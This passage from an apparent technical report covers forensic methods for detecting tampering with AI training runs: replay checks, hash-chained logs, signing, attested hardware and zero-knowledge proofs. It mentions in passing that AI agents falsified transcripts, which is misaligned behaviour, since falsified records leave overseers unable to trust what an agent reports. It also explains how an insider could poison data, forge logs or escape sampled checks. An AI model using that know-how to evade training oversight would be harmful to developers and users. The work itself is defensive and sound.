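The intervals on either side show that the software and hardware are close enough to the original. The third row is the most valuable, because it tests a specific alternative to the official record. If the recovered file reproduces the checkpoint and the approved file doesn't, the run very likely used the recovered file.

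Without that file, investigators can still find out when the tampering began by comparing the replay's loss at each step with the metrics log. A replay without the tampering uses the same batches, so its losses should closely match the logged ones, with no differences caused by batch variation. In the example, they would agree for 300 steps and then diverge at step 40,301, unless someone had forged the log.

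If the replay finds a mismatch, investigators should still check the other selected intervals. In a test of *ReplayAudit* on a model with 7 billion parameters, the verifier drew ten steps at random after the trainer had sealed the records. Seven passed, and the verifier stopped when the eighth, step 35, failed. It never checked step 51, which a separate test showed it would have rejected.

Investigators may not have access to suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain the suspicious stretch of training on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often, so that an outsider has to replay only a small part. If the suspect works for the developer, someone else has to run the retraining.

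### What a match can clear

Replay tests whether the declared inputs lead from one checkpoint to the next, but not whether those inputs were the right ones. If the attacker altered the approved file and nobody restored it, the replay will use the altered file and match perfectly. The same is true of a harmful seed chosen before the run, or a modified PyTorch library that is still in the container image. Investigators should get the data and software from sources the suspect couldn't change, such as a fresh download of the library, and check them against any hashes the company stored elsewhere during training.

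The starting checkpoint can mislead them in the same way. If they replay steps 41,001 to 42,000 and get an exact match, the match clears only those 1,000 steps. The checkpoint at step 41,000 already contains the effect of the altered file, so the original run and the replay both inherit it. Similarly, if someone edited the checkpoint at step 40,000 and restarted the run from it, every later interval would match, and only the interval ending at step 40,000 would fail.

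Jia and colleagues deal with this by requiring a "chain of trust". A run that starts from an existing model needs a proof for that model too, and so on back to random starting weights. The verifier tests whether the starting weights look like a sample from the declared random distribution. On average, the smaller classifier's weights failed this test after seven training steps and the larger one's after a single step, when both classifiers were still barely better than guessing. But a forger can choose convenient starting weights that pass a statistical test, so it is safer for the verifier to regenerate the starting weights from a seed that the company fixed in advance.

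## Telling tampering from faults, bugs and authorised changes

A failed replay shows that a stretch of training differed from the company's records, but not why. The cause may be an attacker, a faulty chip, a software bug or an engineer who changed a setting and didn't record it. Large runs go wrong so often that investigators will find plenty of anomalies even if nobody tampered with the training.

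### How often honest runs go wrong

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and probably more than 70 automatic ones. During the run, the team also lowered the learning rate, tightened gradient clipping, briefly tried another optimizer and moved to a newer version of the training software. A replay with the original settings would not match the original run wherever one of these changes applied.

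Google's PaLM had about 20 loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss), according to *COPUS* (2026). The model's developers went back to about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch that had triggered it.

The training run for Llama 3's largest model was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) classes 47 of these interruptions as planned, including updates to the configuration or dataset. About 78% of the other 419 had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Automation handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. An unexplained manual restart would therefore be much stranger in this run than in the OPT run.

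More recent training runs are also interrupted often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts incidents across 778,135 training jobs in three months. Engineers restarted jobs 9,582 times to change code or data, which was 17.3% of all incidents. About 9% were storage problems, such as full disks. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, reports a failure rate of one every 18 minutes at that scale.

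*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives an unusually detailed training history of a 375-billion-parameter model. In 450,000 steps of pretraining, the run went back past its latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, and 35 of these rollbacks followed a loss spike. The run also restarted from step 200,500 more than 40 times, because the loss kept spiking and the automatic monitor had no limit on repeated attempts. The developers had left out the limit on purpose so that repeated failures would alert an engineer, but without that explanation the job records could easily look like sabotage.

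Restarts also leave several versions of the same steps in the metrics log. Investigators have to work out which branch led to the finished model before they replay anything. If they replay from a checkpoint on one branch and compare the result with a checkpoint on another, the two may not match even though both checkpoints are genuine.

### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption happens when a chip calculates something wrongly and reports no error. It is the hardware fault easiest to mistake for tampering, because it can change the weights without stopping the run.

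Silent data corruption caused six of the Llama 3 interruptions. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) estimates that about one in 1,000 chips causes it. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about 16 faulty ones.

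A hardware fault may not be visible in the loss. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed tests for silent corruption and trained the same model on each of them and on a healthy machine. During pretraining, the losses were nearly identical, but the weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. Most of the fine-tuned models were about as accurate as the healthy machine's, but one had a loss spike near the end of fine-tuning and then got every question wrong on one test.

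In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao flipped bits during training. Some flips produced small loss spikes that they couldn't distinguish from ordinary ones. Sudden jumps in the attention logits, the scores that determine how much the model uses each earlier token, were a much stronger sign of corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that only about 1% of 600 million corrupted values were infinities or other invalid numbers, so searching for these would miss most corruption.

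Silent corruption usually comes from a particular machine. On a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven machines. In one case, 32 consecutive weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than 10 million, and Salpekar and colleagues identified the machine that held them. Training on an altered file would normally change far more weights, by much smaller amounts. A direct edit could change only 32 weights, though, so investigators should also compare the results of the same calculation on the suspect machine and a healthy one.

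If investigators don't know which machine to suspect, they can use ByteDance's method of replaying the job on groups of machines. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. Machines 12 to 15 form one group in the first round, and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 form one in the second. If only those two groups fail, machine 13 is faulty, because it is the only machine in both.

A clean test doesn't rule out a hardware fault. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of cases. After two months, the machine may also have been repaired or replaced.

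### What each innocent cause leaves behind

Telling these causes apart takes a lot of work. In 89.9% of the failures studied in *L4* (2025), engineers had to analyse the logs by hand. The table lists the records that can help most.

| Innocent cause | Typical pattern | What separates it from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware crash | The run stops, then repeats the steps since the last checkpoint | A machine error just before the scheduler's restart |
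| Silent data corruption | Wrong values, often with a normal loss | The same machine makes errors again in a controlled test |
| Authorised rollback | The run repeats steps from an earlier checkpoint | An approval or monitor alert, with a matching job restart |
| Skipped batch | The data order departs from the index | A logged spike and a skip rule that was already in the code |
| Setting changed by hand | The learning rate or another setting changes, often at a restart | A change request from before the restart |
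| Software bug | Similar errors in other runs with the same version | The recorded code reproduces the error |
| Unusual approved data | Spikes or dips at particular places in the data | The approved files contain the odd text, and a replay reproduces the pattern |
| Storage failure | Gaps or damaged files, often in several jobs | Errors on the storage server and in unrelated jobs |

The time of an approval won't always match the time of the restart. ByteDance's system holds back non-urgent code changes until the next failure, or for up to 24 hours by default, so an approval can be a day older than the restart, and new code can start running just after an unrelated crash. ByteDance's engineers also sometimes go back a few training steps on purpose to check that an update leaves the losses exactly the same.

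A planned change of training phase can look like tampering. K2-Horizon's second phase kept the weights but discarded the optimizer state and restarted the step counter at one. The next stage started from an average of four checkpoints. Investigators who didn't know about these decisions might conclude that an attacker had reset the optimizer or edited the weights.

Skipped batches can resemble an attack on the data order. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the Ling models, reports that the training software skipped updates during loss spikes and put their data back into later batches at random. In such a run, each departure from the planned order should trace back to a loss spike.

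A loss spike doesn't prove that the batch is bad. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) skipped high-loss batches in a small model, which only delayed the spikes, and concluded that the weights and optimizer state were unstable. Sometimes the data is responsible. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reported two early spikes caused by text such as one token repeated over and over. Duplicate documents also caused 16 small dips in the loss per phase, because they were at about the same place in each of 16 equal pieces of the dataset.

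Bugs can affect the data without causing a crash. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a collection of 18 real silent training errors, including a data-loader seeding bug and data lost in transfers between GPUs. *TTrace* (2025) found three new silent bugs in the latest stable releases of two widely used NVIDIA training libraries, and NVIDIA confirmed all three.

In the 200-step example, a faulty chip or a loss spike wouldn't make the run open another file. A bug that produced the wrong path might, but the most likely innocent explanation is an authorised replacement that nobody recorded.

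### Working out the odds

Investigators can combine evidence by starting with the odds of tampering and multiplying them by how much likelier each finding is under tampering than under an innocent explanation. Suppose the odds that an unexplained break in a run's records is tampering are 1 to 1,000. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. Investigators then find a replay mismatch, which is 100 times likelier under tampering, and a gap in the storage log, which is 20 times likelier. If the two findings are independent, the odds become

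(1/1,000) × 100 × 20 = 2

or 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 67%.

The company then discovers that a storage server failed that night. If this fully explains the gap, the gap is no longer evidence of tampering, so the factor of 20 becomes 1 and the odds return to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the same failure also damaged the checkpoint, it could explain the mismatch too, and the odds would go back to 1 to 1,000. In that case, the calculation treated the two findings as independent when they had a common cause. Investigators should still check who could have caused the storage failure.

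The starting odds matter just as much. At 1 to 100,000, the original evidence would give only 1 to 50.

The multipliers should come from tests where possible. OVIG's highest false rejection rate, for example, is 1.1%. At that rate, if tampering always caused a rejection, a rejection would be about 91 times as likely under tampering as in an honest replay.

Such ratios can be very uncertain. The detector for silent corruption in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 67% of injected faults and raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps, a ratio of about 1,090. A single false alarm can't rule out a true rate three times higher, which would reduce the ratio to about 360. The ratio also can't be used as the multiplier for tampering, because it compares faulty hardware with clean training, and a test that reacts equally to tampering and hardware faults can't distinguish between them.

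As with unusual losses, a gap is weaker evidence of tampering if investigators found it by searching the whole run. If an untampered log has a gap on one night in 100, a three-month run has about a 60% chance of at least one gap.

### When records are missing

A missing record is evidence of tampering only if the record would normally exist. Suppose the storage log is missing on 1% of ordinary nights, and that an attacker would delete it 20% of the time. A missing log is then 20 times more likely if there was tampering than if there wasn't. But if the company never turned the log on, it would be missing either way, so its absence isn't evidence of anything. If the log was on and investigators find it intact, the odds of tampering are multiplied by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8, so an intact log does little to rule out tampering.

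Routine deletion explains many missing records. K2-Horizon's developers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but later deleted most of them, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. Under that policy, a missing checkpoint from step 40,250 would be normal, but a missing one from step 40,000 would need an explanation. Llama 3's developers kept detailed records of communication between GPUs in a buffer that overwrites its oldest entries. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that routine operation can also destroy training data in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Completed attempts can be lost when the system shuts down the containers storing them.

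Investigators can find out what is normal by looking at the same log on other nights and at other jobs that used the same server. If every job has a gap, the server probably failed, but deletion is much more likely if only one job has a gap and it runs from 02:20 to 03:00.

Sometimes records only seem to be missing. For a run on 504 GPUs, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 23 abnormal endings in the metrics dashboard but 17 failures in the hardware records. The dashboard total was for training sessions that had ended and the hardware total was for errors, so the two didn't have to match.

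### Four separate conclusions

Investigators need separate evidence to show that the training run's state changed, that the change was unauthorised, that it affected the model, and that a particular account or person was responsible.

In the 200-step example, the storage log and the failed replay are strong evidence that the run's data and weights differed from the official record, but they don't show whether anyone had permission. To find that out, investigators need the approval records and interviews with the people who could have authorised a replacement. A missing approval is much weaker evidence in a team that often agrees changes in conversation than in one that records them all. ByteDance's update system, for example, stores every modification in a database, so a code change with no entry would be suspicious.

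A difference in weights doesn't prove a meaningful effect on the model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a healthy machine with a different random seed, 6.7% of its answers changed on one test. Silent corruption generally changed no more answers than the new seed did. If the company retrains from step 40,000 to test for an effect, it should therefore use several seeds with each version of the file.

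An unauthorised change may also never reach the finished model if it happened on a branch that was later abandoned. In K2-Horizon's first phase, 69% of the loss spikes were on abandoned branches.

Identifying the person is usually the hardest part. In the example, if eight engineers could use the run's service account and were equally likely to be responsible, the odds for any one of them would be 1 to 7. Suppose investigators then trace the altered file to one engineer's laptop, and this finding is nine times as likely if that engineer did it as if someone else did. The odds rise only to 9 to 7, a probability of about 56%. The probability is lower still if an outsider could also have gained access.

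An intruder with a stolen password leaves much the same sign-in records as the account's owner. Intruders have good reason to choose an account with access to the training data, so an engineer's permissions are weak evidence that the engineer was responsible. Building-entry records or logs from the engineer's laptop could help, and might clear the engineer. A physical security key makes a stolen password less useful, but malware on the laptop could still act through the account after the engineer signs in.

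## Records that an insider cannot quietly rewrite

In the 200-step example, the case depends mostly on the storage log. A storage administrator could have deleted the 40 minutes of reads from that log, or changed the file name in them, and the timeline would then have matched the repository. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect such an edit, though it doesn't prevent it.

### Hash chains

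The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the entry's own text and on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function, and the bar means the program joins the two pieces before hashing them. Suppose the attacker later edits the 02:20 entry to name the approved file. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

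| Time | Original entry | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:19 | Run reads the approved file | 7c1a | 7c1a |
| 02:20 | Run opens another file | e05b | 31f8 |
| 02:21 | Run reads 80 megabytes | 94d2 | c6a0 |
| 02:22 | Run reads 80 megabytes | 2b7e | 88f3 |

If the attacker changes only the text, the stored hash e05b no longer matches it. If they correct that hash too, the next one is wrong, so they have to recalculate every later hash in the log. A computer can do this quickly, and the forged chain is then consistent, so nobody could detect the edit from the log alone.

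But the last hash is now 88f3 instead of 2b7e. If the company had given 2b7e to someone outside the attacker's reach, such as an auditor, comparing the two hashes would expose the edit. That one hash protects every entry before it. A copy on the same server would be useless, because the attacker could replace it along with the log.

The attacker can rewrite an entry undetected only until the company lodges the next hash. If the company lodges one every midnight, the attacker has 21 hours after the switch ends at 03:00 to rewrite the night's entries. If it lodges one every minute, they have at most a minute to rewrite each entry.

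### Merkle trees and proofs of growth

To check one entry in a hash chain against a lodged hash, an auditor needs every entry after it, which could be millions of confidential lines. Merkle trees avoid this, and *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), a paper from Germany's federal information security office, applies them to training records.

For a log of eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the lodged root. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20. *Right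 to History* (2026) cites a design with a 3-kilobyte proof for 80 million events.

A company can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor holds R₄, the root from when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the company supplies the new root, R₈, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor checks that

R₈ = H(R₄ | h₅₋₈)

If so, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify secure websites, uses such proofs for billions of them. A dishonest company could still keep two versions of a log and show each to different outsiders, so the outsiders need to compare the roots they hold.

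Hashing log entries takes little time and memory. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports a Merkle log that handled over 130,000 entries per second in less than 5 megabytes of memory and took 23 milliseconds to verify an entry. By comparison, the run in the example completes one step every 12 seconds. Hashing its data and checkpoints would take longer, because the program has to read every byte.

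A dataset can have a root too. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) proposes a pipeline in which the training program checks the dataset's root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match the published one. The paper suggests publishing the root in Git, Certificate Transparency or a blockchain. The attacker in the example rewrote the Git history, so Git would be suitable only if someone independent kept a copy.

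### Four kinds of protection

One way to protect a record is to give its hash to an outside witness. Write-once storage prevents a file from being changed or deleted before a set date. A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds the private key. Attested hardware measures the software it is running and signs the measurement with a key protected by the chip.

| Protection | What it prevents or exposes | Whom the company has to trust | What defeats it |
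|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Deleting or overwriting a record | The storage provider, and any administrator who can lift the lock | Storing a false record in the first place |
| Signature | Changing a signed file without the key | Whoever holds the key | Stealing the key, or getting its holder to sign something false |
| Outside witness | Rewriting a record after lodging its hash | The witness | Altering the record before lodging its hash |
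| Attested hardware | Secretly running different software | The chip maker, and whoever decides which software to approve | Hardware flaws, or false data fed to approved software |

Only write-once storage preserves the contents of the record, so it works well alongside an outside witness.

### Signing models and claims about their training

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends that developers sign a manifest listing the hashes of all the files in a model. A user can then recalculate the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest. It recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

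The guidance describes three levels of maturity. The first protects only the finished files, and the second links a model's signature to those of the datasets and other models used to make it. The third adds detailed claims about how the developer made the model, and a user's software can check these claims before running it.

In the 200-step example, signing the finished model would reveal nothing, because the weights would already contain the effects of the altered file. Signing each checkpoint as the run saves it would be more useful, because the attacker then couldn't replace the checkpoint from step 40,000 without the signing key.

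The Coalition warns that attackers can steal signing keys and cites the SolarWinds breach as an example, although those intruders got a valid signature on their backdoor without needing a stolen key. The guidance also describes short-lived certificates, which limit how long a stolen key is useful.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign a set of claims covering the data versions, code, software environment, settings and seeds, hardware, and a checksum of the training log. The signature binds these claims to the model's hash, so nobody can attach them to a different model. An automated gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the model.

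This is a position paper with a plan for measuring delays and false alarms but no results yet. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that the gate's checks can't rule out subtle backdoors. In the example, the company would probably sign a claim that the run used the approved file, because its configuration specifies that file.

### Attested hardware in Atlas

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use hardware to make such claims harder to falsify. Their system, developed at Intel, runs the training software in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the machine that shields its memory from the machine's operator. For each stage of the model's production, Atlas does the following:

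1. It hashes the datasets, models and settings that go in, and compares the hashes with a list of approved values.
2. It records the hardware's measurements of the software, along with what the software does to the files.
3. It hashes the output and signs the whole record with a key from the protected environment.
4. It includes the hashes of the earlier stages' records, and adds the new record to an append-only Merkle log.

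If Atlas checked every file the loader opened, the altered file in the example would fail the first step. To get it through, the attacker would have to add the file's hash to the list of approved values, so someone else should control that list. Atlas assumes that the service holding the list is trustworthy.

In preliminary tests, Atlas made training less than 8% slower. The tests covered a model that ranks search results and the fine-tuning of BERT, a fairly small language model, so they are weak evidence of the overhead on a large pretraining run. The prototype uses an Intel technology that protects the main processor, but most of the calculation in a large run happens on GPUs, which need separate protection. Atlas also does not try to defend against physical attacks or against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing.

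### Committing to a run while it happens

Berghoff's scheme works without special hardware. The developer puts the training settings, hashes of the data, the order of the examples, and regular checkpoints into a Merkle tree and signs the root. An auditor then replays randomly chosen stretches of the training run.

Berghoff points out that an attacker could declare a normal number of steps for one stretch of training, actually run many more, and use the extra steps to train on poisoned data. Only replaying that stretch would reveal the false count.

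A record of every step leaves less room for this. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that can record the documents used at each step and a commitment to the resulting weights. But its commitment to the dataset covers only the documents' identifiers. Unless the identifiers depend on the documents' contents, someone could alter a document without changing that commitment.

In SciCheck, the trainer records a root for the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) on an outside ledger. The verifier then draws the segments to rerun, using a number that didn't exist when the root was recorded, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. This keeps the trainer from knowing in advance which segments have to be genuine. Nguyen and colleagues report that deleting the checkpoints not needed for these reruns reduces checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. Fixing the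 total number of draws is risky because once they are used up, the trainer knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses*, the system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, records every update and checks a random sample of them during the run. For each update, it does the following:

1. Before the update, it records a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
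2. After the update, it records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It uses a hash of the record so far to generate a random number, which decides whether to check this update. In the tests, it checked 1% of updates.
4. If it checks the update, it repeats the calculation from the old state and compares the sketch and the optimizer state with the recorded ones. It also compares one randomly chosen weight.
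5. It adds a hash of the previous record, signs the result and sends it to a verifier.

The trainer has to commit to a result before learning whether the system will check it. The state after each update must also match the state before the next, so nobody can insert extra updates between them, which was possible in Berghoff's scheme. Each signing key works for only one record, so someone who steals the current key can't use it to re-sign earlier records.

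#### The sketch and the hashes

The sketch of a weight matrix θ is θQ, where Q is a fixed random matrix that turns each row of weights into a much shorter row. The sketch is fast enough to compute at every update, and anyone who later has a checkpoint can calculate its sketch and look for it in the record.

Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, a change to a row must alter at least l + 1 of its weights to leave the sketch unchanged. For a row of 4,096 weights and a Q with 41 columns, that means at least 42 weights. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so they tested experimentally how well the sketch works with ordinary rounding.

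The optimizer state goes through several rounds of random mixing before the final hash. Two different states have at most a 2⁻ᵀ chance of matching after T rounds, apart from the negligible chance that the final hash fails. With 20 rounds, that limit is about one in a million.

The system also stores a short fingerprint for every sequence of a fixed number of tokens. If investigators recover a suspicious passage, they can search the record to see whether the run used it and at which step. This search is much more precise than testing whether the model remembers the passage, but it finds only exact matches.

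#### What it would catch in the 200-step example

If the training program recorded the altered batches accurately, every check would pass, because the system would repeat each update with the same altered batch. But the hashes of those batches wouldn't match those of the approved data, so investigators could identify all 200 steps.

The attacker might instead record the approved batches while training on the altered ones. Each altered update would then have a 1% chance of a check, and the chance of at least one check would be

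1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

For a single altered update, it would be only 1%. Even if the system checked none of them, the recorded sketches would remain, so investigators could replay the run from step 40,000 and look for the first sketch that differs by more than the normal replay error.

#### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, which they split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, the 100,000-step run in the example would take about 16.5 days instead of 13.9. The system does much of its copying while the GPUs are communicating, so the overhead could be quite different on a cluster of thousands of GPUs.

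The system detected data substitutions with near certainty at the levels earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But the researchers spread the substitutions evenly through the run. An attacker who concentrated the poison in a few updates would be much more likely to escape a check.

They also took a finished model with 100 million parameters and tried to change its behaviour on chosen text without changing the sketch. The sketch detected all the modified models they reported. Their proof gives much less assurance about such edits. If someone evaded the sketch by changing only 42 of 2 billion weights, comparing one random weight would find the edit about once in 48 million checks.

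#### The attesting program

Liu and Sharma's system relies on an attesting program that holds the secret keys and runs on the trainer's own machine, where the trainer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. They obfuscate the program and assume that the trainer can't extract its code, modify it undetected or imitate it. A cryptographic proof could replace this assumption, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.

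To test the obfuscation, they gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to produce a valid record that concealed undeclared training data. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours, but an insider might have months, so this test is only weak evidence. They didn't commission a full professional audit and don't claim the obfuscation is completely secure.

The protocol also rejects aborted runs, because otherwise an attacker could keep restarting until the checks missed every altered update. But large training runs often restart for legitimate reasons, so a developer would probably need a separate record for each uninterrupted stretch and a credible explanation for every abandoned stretch.

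### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs, such as a model's weights. For training, it could remove the need to trust an obfuscated program or a chip maker. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 122 seconds each, 100,000 steps would take 141 days to prove one after another, even though LoRA trains only a small part of the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on several high-end GPUs.

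These proofs take so much computation partly because they use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, while GPUs are designed for fast, approximate arithmetic on decimals. The proof also has to cover every intermediate value. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the system allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It fits on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

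Proving full training is harder still. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. They consider this approach impractical for large language models and instead prove how well a finished checkpoint performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer cannot tailor the model to the test.

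For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, and the proofs took less than half a second to check. But this kind of proof doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so a backdoored model with normal scores would pass.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, are much more optimistic. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training, but expect their own design to add only 2–10% to the developer's training costs. The developer would commit to intermediate results throughout the run and prove only the random samples that an auditor requested.

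A check of 4,605 results chosen at random has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1% of all the results, but a 63% chance of missing one that affects only 0.01%.

The design also includes an independent device that records traffic between the machines. Without it, the developer could commit to a consistent set of results for a calculation that never took place.

The 2–10% figure is an estimate for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. They list 13 open problems, the riskiest of which is proving the gradient calculation at a useful scale.

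### The limits of protected records

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If the data loader logs a false file name, the hash chain will protect it. Hashing the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified in 2026 would likewise have preserved the false versions. Berghoff's scheme can establish which data a run used, but not whether that data was already poisoned when the company approved it.

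A log also doesn't help with events that nobody recorded. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) distinguishes between protecting records and deciding which events to capture. The paper's system logs how individual examples move through training and periodically records a root on a blockchain. The developer keeps the full logs, which grow with the number of events.

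In the 200-step example, a perfectly protected storage log would be useless if it didn't include reads. The attacker might also turn logging off for 40 minutes, and the chain would continue normally afterwards. The server can make such a gap visible by adding an entry every minute, even when nothing happens.

Someone with a stolen signing key can produce false records with valid signatures. An outside witness that keeps a dated list of signatures limits the damage, because the thief can't backdate entries on that list. The company can also check the list for signatures it didn't mean to make.

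A hash also can't restore a lost file, so even if the altered file's hash had been lodged, investigators couldn't use it to recover the text the model had learned from. Deleting checkpoints to save space creates a similar problem. In SciCheck, the lodged roots still cover the deleted segments, but nobody can rerun them from the roots.

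## What to record before anything happens

In the 200-step example, investigators can date the tampering only because the company happened to log reads from storage and keep the log for 90 days. They can't recover the altered text because nobody saved a copy. Nobody can create missing records after an incident, so a developer has to choose what to keep before the run starts. Investigators call this preparation forensic readiness.

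In a larger hypothetical run, a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model for 500,000 steps, with 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. At 12 seconds per step, the run takes 69 days.

### Which records matter most

The table ranks seven kinds of record by how much an investigation would lose without them. The sizes are for the whole run.

| Rank | Record | Question nobody can answer without it | Approximate size |
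|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Storage and identity logs | Which account opened or changed a file, and when? | 51 GB |
| 2 | Batch order, seeds and a hash of each sequence | What did the model train on at a given step? | 10 GB |
| 3 | Hashes of code, data and software environment | Did the run use the approved versions? | Under 1 GB |
| 4 | Every change and approval | Did anyone have permission? | Under 1 GB |
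| 5 | Checkpoint hashes | Is this the checkpoint that the run saved? | 16 MB |
| 6 | Full checkpoints with optimizer state | Do the declared data and code lead from one saved state to the next? | 420 TB, at one per 1,000 steps |
| 7 | Gradient summaries | Which steps pushed the model in an unusual direction, if replay isn't possible? | 20 GB |

The first size assumes a 200-byte log entry for every sequence the run reads. Data loaders usually read larger blocks, so a real log would probably be smaller.

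Storage and identity logs come first because the training job doesn't write them, so a tampered data loader can't falsify them. They are much more useful if every person and AI agent has a separate account and the company records who started each session that uses the run's service account.

For the batch order, an eight-byte identifier per sequence is enough:

512 × 8 bytes × 500,000 steps ≈ 2 GB

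The record has to list the sequences that actually went into each batch, because a shuffle index shows only the planned order. Someone could also change a sequence's text without changing its identifier, so the record needs a 32-byte hash of each sequence's text, which takes another 8.2 GB. An eight-byte hash would save space but is too short, because a computer can find two texts with the same eight-byte hash after roughly four billion attempts.

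Banerjee and Aarne would also record where each piece of text came from, including the address and download time for web pages and the model that generated any synthetic text. They cite research on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to it. This works when both models derive from the same base model. Reading the text may reveal nothing, so the name of the model that wrote it could be the only clue.

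The hashes of the environment should cover the libraries as the run loads them, at the start and after every restart. A hash of the container's image wouldn't reveal later changes, such as the alleged ones in the ByteDance case. Banerjee and Aarne also warn that an attacker could replace a data filter with a less accurate one, so the company should hash its filters too.

An approval record should identify the exact change, the person who approved it, and when it starts and ends. Without one, investigators can't rule out an authorised replacement in the 200-step example.

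Checkpoint hashes remain useful after the company deletes the checkpoints, because investigators can compare the hashes with the result of an exact replay. Hashing the full state after every step would add only 16 MB in total, but each hash requires reading 840 GB of memory spread across the GPUs.

Gradient summaries come last because replay can recreate them if the right data and checkpoints survive. Nobody has shown that the summaries would reveal a change as short as 200 steps in a long run. The estimate in the table is for a sketch of 10,000 numbers per step.

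### The storage budget

If the company stores the weights and Adam's two running averages in FP32, which takes four bytes per number, a full checkpoint takes

70 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 840 GB

Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps produces 500 checkpoints, or 420 TB. All the other records in the list add up to about 0.08 TB, a tenth of a single checkpoint.

| What the company keeps | Size | Storage cost per year |
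|---|---|---|
| Everything in the list except full checkpoints | 0.08 TB | $20 |
| A copy of all the tokens the run read | 8.4 TB | $2,000 |
| A full checkpoint every 10,000 steps | 42 TB | $10,000 |
| A full checkpoint every 5,000 steps | 84 TB | $20,000 |
| A full checkpoint every 1,000 steps | 420 TB | $101,000 |
| A full checkpoint every 100 steps | 4,200 TB | $1 million |
| A full checkpoint every step | 420,000 TB | $101 million |

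The costs assume a price of $20 per terabyte per month, with one copy of everything and no charges for moving data.

The last row is close to the most complete record that Banerjee and Aarne consider. They suggest storing some or all of the weights, gradients, optimizer state, settings, losses, seeds and data at every step, and expect this to create "major storage bottlenecks". Nearly all of the storage problem comes from the weights, gradients and optimizer state. The company can easily record the settings, losses, seeds and batch order at every step.

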